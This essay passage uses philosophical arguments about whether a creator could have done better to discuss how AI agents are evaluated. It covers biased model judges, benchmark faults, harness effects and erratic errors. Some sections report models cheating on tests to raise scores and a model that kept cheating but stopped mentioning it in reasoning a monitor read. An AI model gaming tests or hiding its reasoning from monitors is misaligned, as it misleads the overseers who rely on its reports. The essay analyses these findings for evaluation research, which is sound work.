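Language models now do much of the judging of other AI systems, and they have their own biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested for six, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers that the majority supposedly favours, but it did not test for outcome bias.

A judge can also make nearly the opposite mistake and reward bad decisions because they sound good. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language-model judge compared AI systems that advise on when to intervene. It ranked highest the system whose decisions had the worst outcomes, which recommended too much intervention but did so fluently. The result comes from one family of judges and one task. The researchers also scored outcomes against their own standard for the right decision, so the finding shows that the judge disagreed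 with that standard, not that anyone was harmed.

Baron and Hershey's method would be easy to adapt for these judges. An experimenter could take the log of an agent's run, write one ending in which the task succeeds and another in which it fails by chance, and ask the judge to rate only the agent's conduct. If the log contains all the information the agent had and states the odds, the two ratings should be the same. If the log leaves something out, such as the results of a search, the judge could reasonably rate the failed run a little lower, because the agent may have ignored a warning in them.

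## What a better action shows about the agent

Suppose an evaluator judges an agent's action without considering the result, and correctly concludes that the agent could have acted better. Then, by P2, the agent itself could have been better, other things being equal.

Applying P2 to a human being adds little, since nobody thinks that a doctor who forgot to ask about allergies was the best possible doctor. P2 matters in the argument about a perfect creator because an unsurpassable being can't be improved even slightly. People who evaluate doctors or AI agents want to know whether an agent that acts less well is, other things being equal, worse than one that acts better in the same situation. Most of the arguments about P2 are also relevant to this more specific comparison.

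### Do good actions make a good agent, or reveal one?

Thomas Morris suggested two reasons for accepting P2. Kraay calls them the production thesis, that good actions make an agent good, and the expression thesis, that good actions show how good an agent already is.

The production thesis goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that people become good partly by doing good. A man who makes himself visit his sick aunt every week may come to care about her, and if he had visited more often, he might have become kinder. But Morris denies that God could improve this way, because only a being with moral potential can become better by practice, and a perfect being has no room to improve.

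On the expression thesis, the man visits his aunt because he is already kind. Morris thinks that human actions always express how good we are, even when we act from weakness of will. He accepts that God's actions also express God's goodness, but he doesn't accept that they must express it perfectly. He argues that failing to do one's best reveals a flaw only if doing one's best was possible, and that it isn't possible when there is no best world.

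Kraay replies that Morris begs the question in both cases, as Langtry did about P1, by assuming that a perfect being is possible. Morris needs a separate reason to believe this or to doubt P2. But Rowe gives no argument for P2 either, so Kraay calls the result a stalemate.

In one of Morris's examples, which doesn't depend on any claim about God, he gives you five dollars when he could have given ten. You don't need the money and he doesn't owe you anything. Morris is not convinced that someone who gave you ten would have been a better person, all else equal. Kraay agrees that there is no strict relation between the size of a gift and the goodness of the giver, but he thinks P2 requires only that some better action would have made the giver a better person. There probably is such an action, even if it isn't giving ten dollars.

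This defence makes P2 more plausible but less useful. If we can learn something about a giver from a thousand-dollar gift but not from a ten-dollar one, then small differences in conduct may not be evidence of which agent is better, and an evaluator can't rely on P2 to separate two agents that behaved almost equally well.

Rowe is inclined to accept something like the expression thesis, provided that the agent's motive is to bring about something good. The condition is needed because a man who gives a beggar fifty dollars to impress his date has not shown much generosity. Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, objects that even with a good motive, the quality of the result can vary with luck and other people's interference while the agent remains equally good.

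Langtry also finds an ambiguity in Rowe's claim that a being falls short of perfection if it knowingly does less good than it could. "Doing less good" can mean acting less well or acting in a way that has worse consequences. Langtry finds the claim plausible in the first sense, but thinks that only people who already judge actions purely by their consequences have reason to accept it in the second. So he accepts something close to P2 and mainly argues against the step from outcomes to actions. Similarly, the complaint that a surgeon "did less good than she could have" may mean that she operated badly or that her patient benefited less than he might have.

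### A longer record

Some agents do more good than others because they have more opportunities. Dahmer would have been no better a man if the police had caught him sooner. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder add the case of Mother Teresa, who would have cared for fewer destitute people if an assassin had killed her in 1990, but would not have been a worse person. Daniel Howard-Snyder later told Kraay that their story about Jove had been aimed at P2 from the start.

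These cases don't refute P2, though, because a longer record contains more actions, not necessarily better ones. If Mother Teresa had died in 1990, she would not have acted any worse on the days when she was alive. P2 is about what follows if she could have acted better on one of those days. The examples do refute the idea that we can measure an agent by adding up all the good it has done. An AI agent that has fixed 10,000 bugs is no better than an identical copy that has fixed ten.

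If the total doesn't measure the agent, perhaps we should also consider what the agent would have done in other situations. *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth* (Sorensen, 2014) discusses Oskar Schindler, the businessman who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis. If Schindler had gone into another line of work, he might never have been able to protect anyone. Does the praise he deserves depend on whether he would have helped in most other situations or in hardly any?

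Sorensen distinguishes five answers. At one extreme, only what Schindler actually did counts, and at the other, only what he would have done in other situations. In between, both count, and the actual situation may carry more weight than any other, the same weight, or less than some.

Sorensen thinks that what an agent would have done matters, but what it actually does matters more. One argument for the opposing view, that actual conduct counts for nothing, is that we assess drivers with a standardised test, not by how their journey went on a particular day. Sorensen replies that it would be very strange if a day's accidents had no bearing at all on how well someone drives, or if a person's actual cruelty had no bearing on his moral worth.

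Sorensen is concerned with praise and blame, which reasonably depend on what someone actually did. The comparison with driving tests works better for competence. An easy journey does not make someone a better driver, and an examiner can use it only as a sample of how that person drives. Someone deciding whether to use an AI agent next month is in the same position as the examiner.

### What an agent will settle for

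Rowe's strongest argument concerns Thor, who picked world 888 without a random device. In it, Rowe compares what agents are prepared to accept, which doesn't depend on luck or on how many opportunities they had.

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder consider several reasons for thinking that Thor, who chose world 888, is better than Jove, whose device gave him world 777, and they reject them all. Thor's better world doesn't make him better than Jove, because Juno's world 999 is better still and Juno is no better than Jove. Another possible reason is that Thor chose deliberately, and they admit that we would think more of a parent who compared schools than of one who left her son's school to chance. But if Thor rejects world 777 because 888 is better, he should also reject 888 because 889 is better, and he will end up creating nothing. If he chose 888 because he likes waterfalls and jagged peaks,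 his taste in scenery doesn't make him better than Jove.

Rowe replied by changing the story. In *Can God be Free?*, Thor rejects worlds 1 to 800 because he can make a better one, then draws at random from the rest and gets 888. Jove was prepared to accept worlds that Thor rejects, including 777. Chance now plays the same part in both stories, and the two creators differ only in their standards. Rowe concludes that we have reason to think Thor is better.

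Comparing the creators' cutoffs is stronger evidence about them than comparing their worlds. Suppose the series stopped at world 1,000 and both creators still drew lots, Jove from all 1,000 worlds and Thor from the top 200. Jove would get the better world about 10% of the time, so comparing one world from each would sometimes favour him, while comparing their cutoffs would always favour Thor.

Rowe compares these standards to his own rule for buying apples. He prefers Galas to Jonathans and never buys Jonathans when Galas are available, but he will buy Jonathans if there is nothing better. So if he comes home with Jonathans, we can't conclude that he has low standards unless we know that the shop had Galas. To infer an agent's standards from its choices, we need to know what its options were.

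Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder respond by asking whether Thor has a reason for his cutoff. If he does, it must not be frivolous, such as a fondness for a certain number, or a reason that Jove already uses to sort worlds. It also must not be a reason to reject the worlds that Thor accepts, as "there is a better one" would be. A rule against worlds with pointless suffering isn't frivolous and doesn't rule out the worlds that Thor accepts, but Jove could adopt it too. If there are only finitely many suitable rules, we can suppose that Jove uses the highest, so Thor can't have a higher one. They think it would be odd if there were infinitely many.

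If Thor has no reason for his cutoff, they continue, he may have chosen it arbitrarily, and if so he deserves no credit for it. Or his compassion or perfectionism may prevent him from accepting less. He then behaves as though he were following a rule, and we can ask the same questions about that rule as about the others.

Kraay finds fault with both sides. Rowe claims that Jove and Thor could be following the same principle, which forbids creating a good world that one judges not good enough when one could create a better one. Kraay objects that this wording hides their disagreement about which worlds are good enough. He thinks Rowe would do better to admit that Thor's rule is higher and deny that there is a highest rule.

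In his earlier article, Kraay gives some reasons to deny it. Many of the features that make worlds good come in degrees, such as the number of creatures who enjoy living there. A rule that requires a million happy creatures could always be replaced by one that requires two million. If worlds can keep getting better without end, it is hard to see why stricter rules should become unreasonable at some point. Kraay admits that this argument is not decisive. But even if Jove did use the highest rule, Kraay's objection to his choice of device would remain.

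Edward Wierenga defends Jove differently, by suggesting there may be no worst acceptable world. Jove and Thor would then each reject infinitely many worlds and accept infinitely many, and neither would have any basis for setting his standard where he does. Kraay replies that this defends Jove against the comparison with Thor only by making Jove's own standard arbitrary, which is awkward if Jove is supposed to be perfect. He also denies that the standards would have to be arbitrary, because a standard can have a sound basis, such as a feature that makes worlds good, even if a stricter one is always available.

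Rowe's argument seems right for ordinary agents. A surgeon who won't close a wound until someone has counted the sponges has a better standard than one who doesn't bother, even on a day when neither leaves a sponge behind. She counts to protect the patient, so she also has reason to stop after two or three counts, when the risk of more time under anaesthetic outweighs the benefit of another count. Thor's standard may have no such stopping point.

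### Shortfalls that nobody could avoid

William Hasker argues that a creator with no best world to make isn't at fault for failing to do better. Kraay treats this as an objection to P2 and sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If I necessarily fail to do the best I can, then I necessarily fail to do better than I actually did.
2. If I necessarily fail to do better than I actually did, then failing to do better than I did is not a moral fault.
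3. So if I necessarily fail to do the best I can, failing to do better than I did is not a moral fault.

Kraay accepts the first premise and objects to the second. If there is no best world, nobody could make it, so nobody can be at fault for not making it. But the creator could have made a better world than the one it made, whichever that was, and the lack of a best world doesn't excuse its failure to do so.

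The phrase "I necessarily fail to do better than I actually did" is ambiguous. It may mean only that whatever I do, I don't do better than that. This is true of everyone, including a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient, so the second premise would excuse her too. It may instead mean that I had no better option, which would be a real excuse but isn't true of a creator who could always have made a better world. Hasker's conclusion is also about fault, and one agent can be better than another even if neither is at fault.

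Langtry gives an example that seems to support Hasker's conclusion. A superior being offers to prolong your life by any finite number of good days. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better for you, but it would be foolish to walk away without naming any. Langtry infers that, for some number, naming the next one up would not have been more rational, even though you would have been better off. This repeats his defence of satisficing and has the same weakness, since a theory could permit you to name a trillion days and still rank a trillion and one slightly higher.

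Langtry applies the same reasoning to standards. Alice and Beryl each have to choose from an endless series of worlds, and Beryl insists on a much better world than Alice does. Langtry thinks this may not make Beryl a better person, because he doubts that ever higher standards always go with ever better characters. Even if they did, he says, we should not tell people to reject every standard they could hold. This is good advice, but again it doesn't show that no standard is better than another.

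Zimmerman (2018), in *Ever Better Situations and the Failure of Expression Principles*, says that Rowe's argument assumes that in ideal circumstances an agent's goodness is perfectly expressed in how good an outcome it chooses. He compares this assumption with similar principles about certainty and desire, and argues that we should expect such principles to fail for anyone who can face an infinite range of options.

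Suppose a woman is completely certain that two plus two is four, and we ask her to name the odds at which she would bet on it. If she offers to risk a million dollars to win one, someone slightly less certain could offer the same bet, and she could have offered to risk two million. No odds she names will express complete certainty, but this doesn't show that she has any doubts. In the same way, a perfectly good creator might be unable to choose a world that fully expresses its goodness.

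This is probably the most promising of these objections. If the comparison holds, it gives an independent reason to distrust the inference from choices to goodness, and so avoids Kraay's complaint against Morris. A defender of Rowe could reply that the comparison fails because the woman's certainty doesn't depend on what she bets, whereas a willingness to settle for less good is part of being less good.

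The objections from Zimmerman, Hasker and Langtry apply only if there is no best option, as does Morris's objection about perfect expression. When an agent has finitely many options and we can rank them, one option is at least as good as every other. An agent that knowingly passes over that option can't defend its choice by saying that any choice would have fallen short. The objections about luck, motives and opportunities don't depend on an endless series of better options, and neither does the example of the five-dollar gift.

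A choice can also fail to distinguish agents because it offers too few options. A cashier who finds a wallet with the owner's address inside can return it or keep it, and both a saint and a fairly decent person would return it. Taking the best option shows only that the agent meets the standard needed to choose it. An easy test of an AI system has the same limitation.

### One action and the policy behind it

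Each token in a language model's answer comes from a finite vocabulary, and each answer has a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite, though enormous. An AI system therefore can't be excused on the ground that no best answer existed, although it may have had no practical way to find one.

Unlike Thor, an AI system may act differently the next time it faces the same choice. Suppose a customer-service agent should check a caller's identity before giving a refund, and it does so in 98% of runs. In one run it skips the check and sends $100 to a thief. Checking would have been better, but it did not require a better agent, because the same agent usually checks.

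P2 still holds in this case. An agent that always checked but otherwise behaved the same would be better. If each missed check costs $100 on average, that agent would save $2 per caller. In general, moving probability *p* from an action worth *v* to one worth *w* raises the expected value by *p*(*w* − *v*). The agent's shortcoming is therefore larger the more often it acts badly, and it is hard to tell how often that is from a single run.

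The production thesis applies to such a system during training but not during an ordinary test. Because the weights stay fixed in a test, a good action can't improve the agent. In reinforcement learning, however, rewarded actions help produce the agent that people later use. If cheating earns the reward, training tends to produce an agent that cheats.

### When cheating raises the score

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured what it calls a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR has a system attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

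*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *h* is the time horizon and β is a positive number that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In a June 2026 post, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, about 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

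Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 20 and cheats its way to a passing score in the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system delivers honest work when nothing stops it from cheating. Most users care about this, but the measure can understate the system's ability. If cheating had been impossible, the system might have solved ten of those 40 tasks, and its success rate would have been 50%.

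Discarding the attempts where the system cheated is fair only if it cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes many of the tasks it would have failed, which is why the 67% in this example is well above 50%.

A score that counts cheating as success measures how often the system can pass by any means. This can matter for security, because finding a way around a test may take skill. But someone who reads the score as a measure of honest work would prefer a system that cheats to an otherwise identical one that fails without cheating.

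The curve can turn a moderate difference in success rates into a much larger difference in time horizons. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by six. If the odds rose sixfold at every task length, the horizon would be six times longer with β = 1 and 36 times longer with β = 0.5. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, and unless the test includes tasks of about that length, the estimate depends heavily on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the lengths tested.

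### Right answers for bad reasons

An agent can also get a correct result through poor reasoning without any cheating. Suppose a model has to find the largest possible value of *ab*, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to 3. It tries *a* = *b* = 1.5, gets 2.25, and stops. The answer is correct, but the model has not shown that 2.25 is the maximum. If it uses the same method for *a*²*b*, it will answer 3.375, although *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 give 4. Knowing how the model reached its first answer therefore helps to predict the error in its second.

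*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu, Jin et al., 2025) tested 29 models on problems of this general kind. Other language models checked the final answers and looked for faults in the reasoning, such as generalising from a few convenient values. When the reasoning also had to be sound, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points for some models. The standard was strict, since a single faulty step failed a solution, and newer models may well do better. But the final answers alone would have given a very misleading picture of how these models reasoned.

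*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compares two ways of training models on school arithmetic problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, but sound reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a learned grader that imitated it. The paper's best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

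In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues (2023) found that grading steps could also produce more correct answers. They trained one grader on human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers, then had each grader pick one of 1,860 solutions to each problem in a harder set of mathematics problems. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the answer grader for 72.4%.

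Grading steps is not always better for training, though. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it tried this approach and abandoned it. Steps in general reasoning are hard to separate and to check, and a model can learn to exploit a learned grader. DeepSeek instead trained the model's reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers, which greatly improved its performance in mathematics and programming. Rewarding results may therefore produce a more capable agent, but an evaluator who wants to know how the agent reasons still has to look at its steps.

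### What a system is trying to do

Rowe's proviso about motives has a counterpart in AI safety. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition is about the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned system may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, just as a well-meaning assistant might. A system that is not aligned may still do exactly what its user wants as long as this serves some other aim.

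This definition separates the quality of the agent from the quality of its results, so a good or bad outcome does not show whether a system is aligned. One objection is that intentions are hard to observe. It is not even clear what it means for a language model to "try" to do something, and an evaluator who can't tell whether a system is aligned may find the definition of little use.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act is one possible source of evidence about what they are trying to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) had one model monitor another's reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor was good at detecting cheating because the other model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat. But when the researchers trained that model with a penalty for such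 thoughts, and pushed the training too far, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. The penalty had made its reasoning worse evidence of what it was trying to do.

Evaluators can also apply Rowe's idea to find out what a system will settle for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the automated tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass showed that it was willing to put the score above the stated task. Evaluators can infer this from behaviour alone, provided the model behaves as it would in ordinary work. A model might follow the instructions only because it recognises the conflict as a test.

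## Which factors a learned system does not control

We can usually tell which parts of an operation were the surgeon's doing. Her steady hand is her own, the stitches are her product, and the hospital's blood supply is part of her circumstances. If we are unsure about something, we can imagine her moving to another hospital and ask whether it would go with her, like her steady hand, or stay behind, like the blood supply.

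A learned system is harder to separate from its circumstances, because people can run the same weights with a different harness, on a different computer or at a different temperature. But we can still ask what stays with the agent from one task to the next. Anything that could change while the agent stayed the same is part of the circumstances. The agent may also never have had any control over some of the things that stay with it.

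### Graders that reject correct work

A faulty grader is the easiest factor to classify because it acts only after the agent has finished, so it changes the score but not the outcome.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

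In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a program that fixes the bug without a function of that name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

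In its summary, OpenAI attributes all of these faults to the tests, but in its detailed account it says that some may lie in the problem descriptions. Either way, an agent could follow the description exactly and still fail. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a good model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited problems.

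OpenAI then recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

Some of these faults help the agent. The AI-assisted review found that 4.1% of the tasks had tests incomplete enough that they could pass an unfinished repair, and the engineers put this at 9.4%. The best pass rate on these tasks has risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

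A faulty grader may not lower every agent's score equally, because an agent may pass an otherwise impossible test by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in the older benchmark that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting had been added in a later version of the software. An equally skilled model that had never seen the release notes would probably have failed.

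### Help from other people

An agent can also find someone else's solution while it is working. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to review runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed off the version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

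The model did not control whether other programmers had written the repair and left it where the model could find it, but looking it up was the model's own action. If Cursor's figures all describe the same runs, Opus looked up the repair for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 percentage points when looking up repairs became harder. It could probably have solved most of those tasks by itself. The 63% is therefore very informative about how the model worked, but it would be a poor guide to how much of its score it owed to other people.

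A customer-service agent may fail because the user gives the wrong booking number. On Kraay's view, what the user freely does isn't part of the agent's product. But if the agent could have asked the user to check the number, it is responsible for not asking and for the lower chance of success that resulted.

### Computing resources

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much these affect success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that specifies recommended resources for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit that stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

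Crashes explain only part of the effect of memory limits on success rates. When Anthropic raised the memory limit to three times the recommended amount, the share of attempts that failed because of the computing system fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the limit altogether, these failures fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost four points. The extra memory now let the model use methods it couldn't have used before.

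One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large collection of standard software, and under a strict memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The agent chooses the method but does not control the limit. The failure depends on the combination of the two, so it can't be divided into a part due to the method and a part due to the limit.

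If the agent could have checked how much memory it had but didn't, it could have acted better. If nothing indicated that memory was short, installing the standard software was a sensible choice that turned out badly.

The effect of resources also varies between benchmarks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, giving the model five times as much memory raised its score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the service that runs the model slows down when busy, but they didn't measure this.

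### Rounding errors

According to Thinking Machines, the variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. Thinking Machines found that adding the same eight numbers in different orders could produce 102 different totals.

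The order of addition depends on how many users' requests the server is handling together. When there are many, the software can give each processor core a complete sum to calculate. When there are few, it may split one sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then add up their partial totals. Splitting the sum slightly changes the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is more probable, and every later token is then based on different text.

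The server would always produce the same results from the same set of requests, but a user doesn't control or even know what other people send. When Thinking Machines repeatedly gave a model one prompt at temperature 0, the company got 80 different completions. After it changed the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all the completions were identical.

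Bjarnason and colleagues found similar instability in much longer tasks. Their 60,000 runs covered three models and two harnesses, and even at temperature 0, repeated scores had standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points. Rounding may not be the only cause, because an agent's tools can also behave differently between runs.

Other users' requests are clearly outside the agent's control, but the agent affects how much they matter. Suppose those requests cause a rounding error that makes each of two agents open a different file first than it otherwise would have. One still finds the bug, and the other never recovers. Both had the same bad luck, so the agent that recovered is more robust.

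### Moving the agent's boundary

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

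| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better harness raises the score by 80 points with low reasoning effort, but by only 36 with maximum effort. Similarly, the choice of reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Adapter, where nearly every score is close to the maximum. We therefore can't isolate the model's contribution by subtracting a fixed number of points, such as 37, for the harness.

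The older GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same kind of effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's usual harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages instead. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

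If the agent is the model alone, the harness is a circumstance. Using a harness that discards the model's reasoning is then like making a chess player forget her plans after every move, and the same agent could have done better in better circumstances. If the agent is the model and harness together, the forgetting is a defect in the agent, and replacing the harness produces a better agent. The weights and the games are the same in both descriptions, but P2 applies to the change of harness in only one of them.

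Either boundary can be right, depending on what someone wants to know. A company buying a finished assistant gets the harness with it, so it should evaluate the two together. A company that plans to build its own harness wants to know how the model would perform in that harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. It can also argue that the harness, even if it handicaps models, tests a useful skill: deciding what to write down. Astra, for example, recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation.

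It is a mistake to change the boundary between model and harness partway through a comparison. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% to Astra without distinguishing the model from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as its own coverage had. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison makes Astra's lead look like 92 points. With the Standard harness for both, the lead is 55 points. Astra is far ahead either way, but the same mistake could reverse the order of two closer models.

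Tools that an agent makes for itself can also become part of the agent. When Astra had a more elaborate harness that let it run code, it wrote programs such as a maze solver for the game it was playing. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. During that game, the solver is a product of the agent's action. If a harness saved the solver for later games, it would become part of the agent because the agent would take it to its next job. Such an agent could improve through its own good actions without any change to its weights.

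### Bad luck and unreliable agents

The random draw of tokens is harder to classify than the harness. The system's policy determines how likely a bad draw is, so it may be fair to count one against the system even though the system doesn't choose which token comes up.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong file at each step of a 500-step job. The chance that it does this at least once is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. For an agent with a 0.01% chance per step, it is about 5%. Each deletion is bad luck, because it was very unlikely at that step. But the agent that ruins 39% of its jobs is worse than the one that ruins 5%, and bad luck doesn't explain the difference.

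The same is true of people. A surgeon whose hand slips in one operation out of 20 doesn't choose to slip. She may be just as conscientious as a colleague whose hand slips in one out of 1,000, and no more to blame. But she is less competent, because she remains more likely to slip in later operations.

Jove chose his device, so we could criticise him for choosing a bad lottery and still separate him from it. A language model didn't choose its policy, but there is no other agent behind the policy that might have chosen a better one, so criticism of the policy is criticism of the system.

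The operator, who usually sets the temperature, may control part of the randomness in a model's behavior. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's original probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that each wrong deletion comes from drawing a token with a probability of 0.1% when the only alternative, at 99.9%, was safe. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of drawing the bad token falls to about one in a million, and the chance of a wrong deletion in 500 steps falls from 39% to 0.05%. We therefore have to state the temperature when we call a model erratic.

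Lowering the temperature makes a mistake more likely when the wrong token is already the most likely one. Variation makes an agent worse only when some of the results it might produce are worse than others. Someone who asks ten times for a name for her café will be glad to get ten different answers.

### Erratic errors and consistent ones

An agent that fails 30% of the time may fail unpredictably or may fail the same tasks every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard equation:

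error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 when the agent makes the same mistakes every time and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For coding problems, the average squared error can be split into bias² and variance on each test that a program passes or fails. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, and the target is always to pass, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For an agent that passes 70% of the time, the error of 0.30 consists of 0.09 from bias² and 0.21 from variance.

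This example also shows that the measure is easy to misread. The agent's error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7, the same as its success rate, and the two are always equal for a single test of this kind. So if two agents take one test, the one that passes more often will count as more incoherent. Over several tests, error-incoherence and success rate can differ. An agent that always passes seven tests and always fails three has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each of the ten 70% of the time has 0.7, although both pass 70% overall.

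Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They kept each model's weights fixed, but in the multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variance in those tests therefore comes from sensitivity to the prompt, not just from sampling.

They found that errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models'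 errors, or slightly more so.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is not what most people mean by the word. A system that hardly ever went wrong would count as very incoherent if its few errors came mostly from variance, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments found no increase in incoherence with model size.

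In comments on that post, one of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Another reply apologised for how the accompanying blog post was written but defended the paper, saying that size does not consistently make errors more coherent and that the effect of longer tasks is extremely robust. The revised blog post also describes the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent.

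*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions, rather than the models, may explain why answers vary more after longer reasoning. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. This is a fair objection to claims about what causes the variation. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a model will perform on similar questions, since the answers vary whatever the reason.

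Another reason for caution is that the equation takes whatever the grader rewards as the right result. If a test rejects a correct repair on every attempt, the failure counts as the agent's bias, and OpenAI's audit suggests that SWE-bench contains many such tests. A further reason is that an agent can be inconsistent across runs but purposeful within each one. For example, an agent might flip a coin before each job and then competently either leak the customer's data or delete it. The harm would vary from run to run, but the customer would not think it was accidental.

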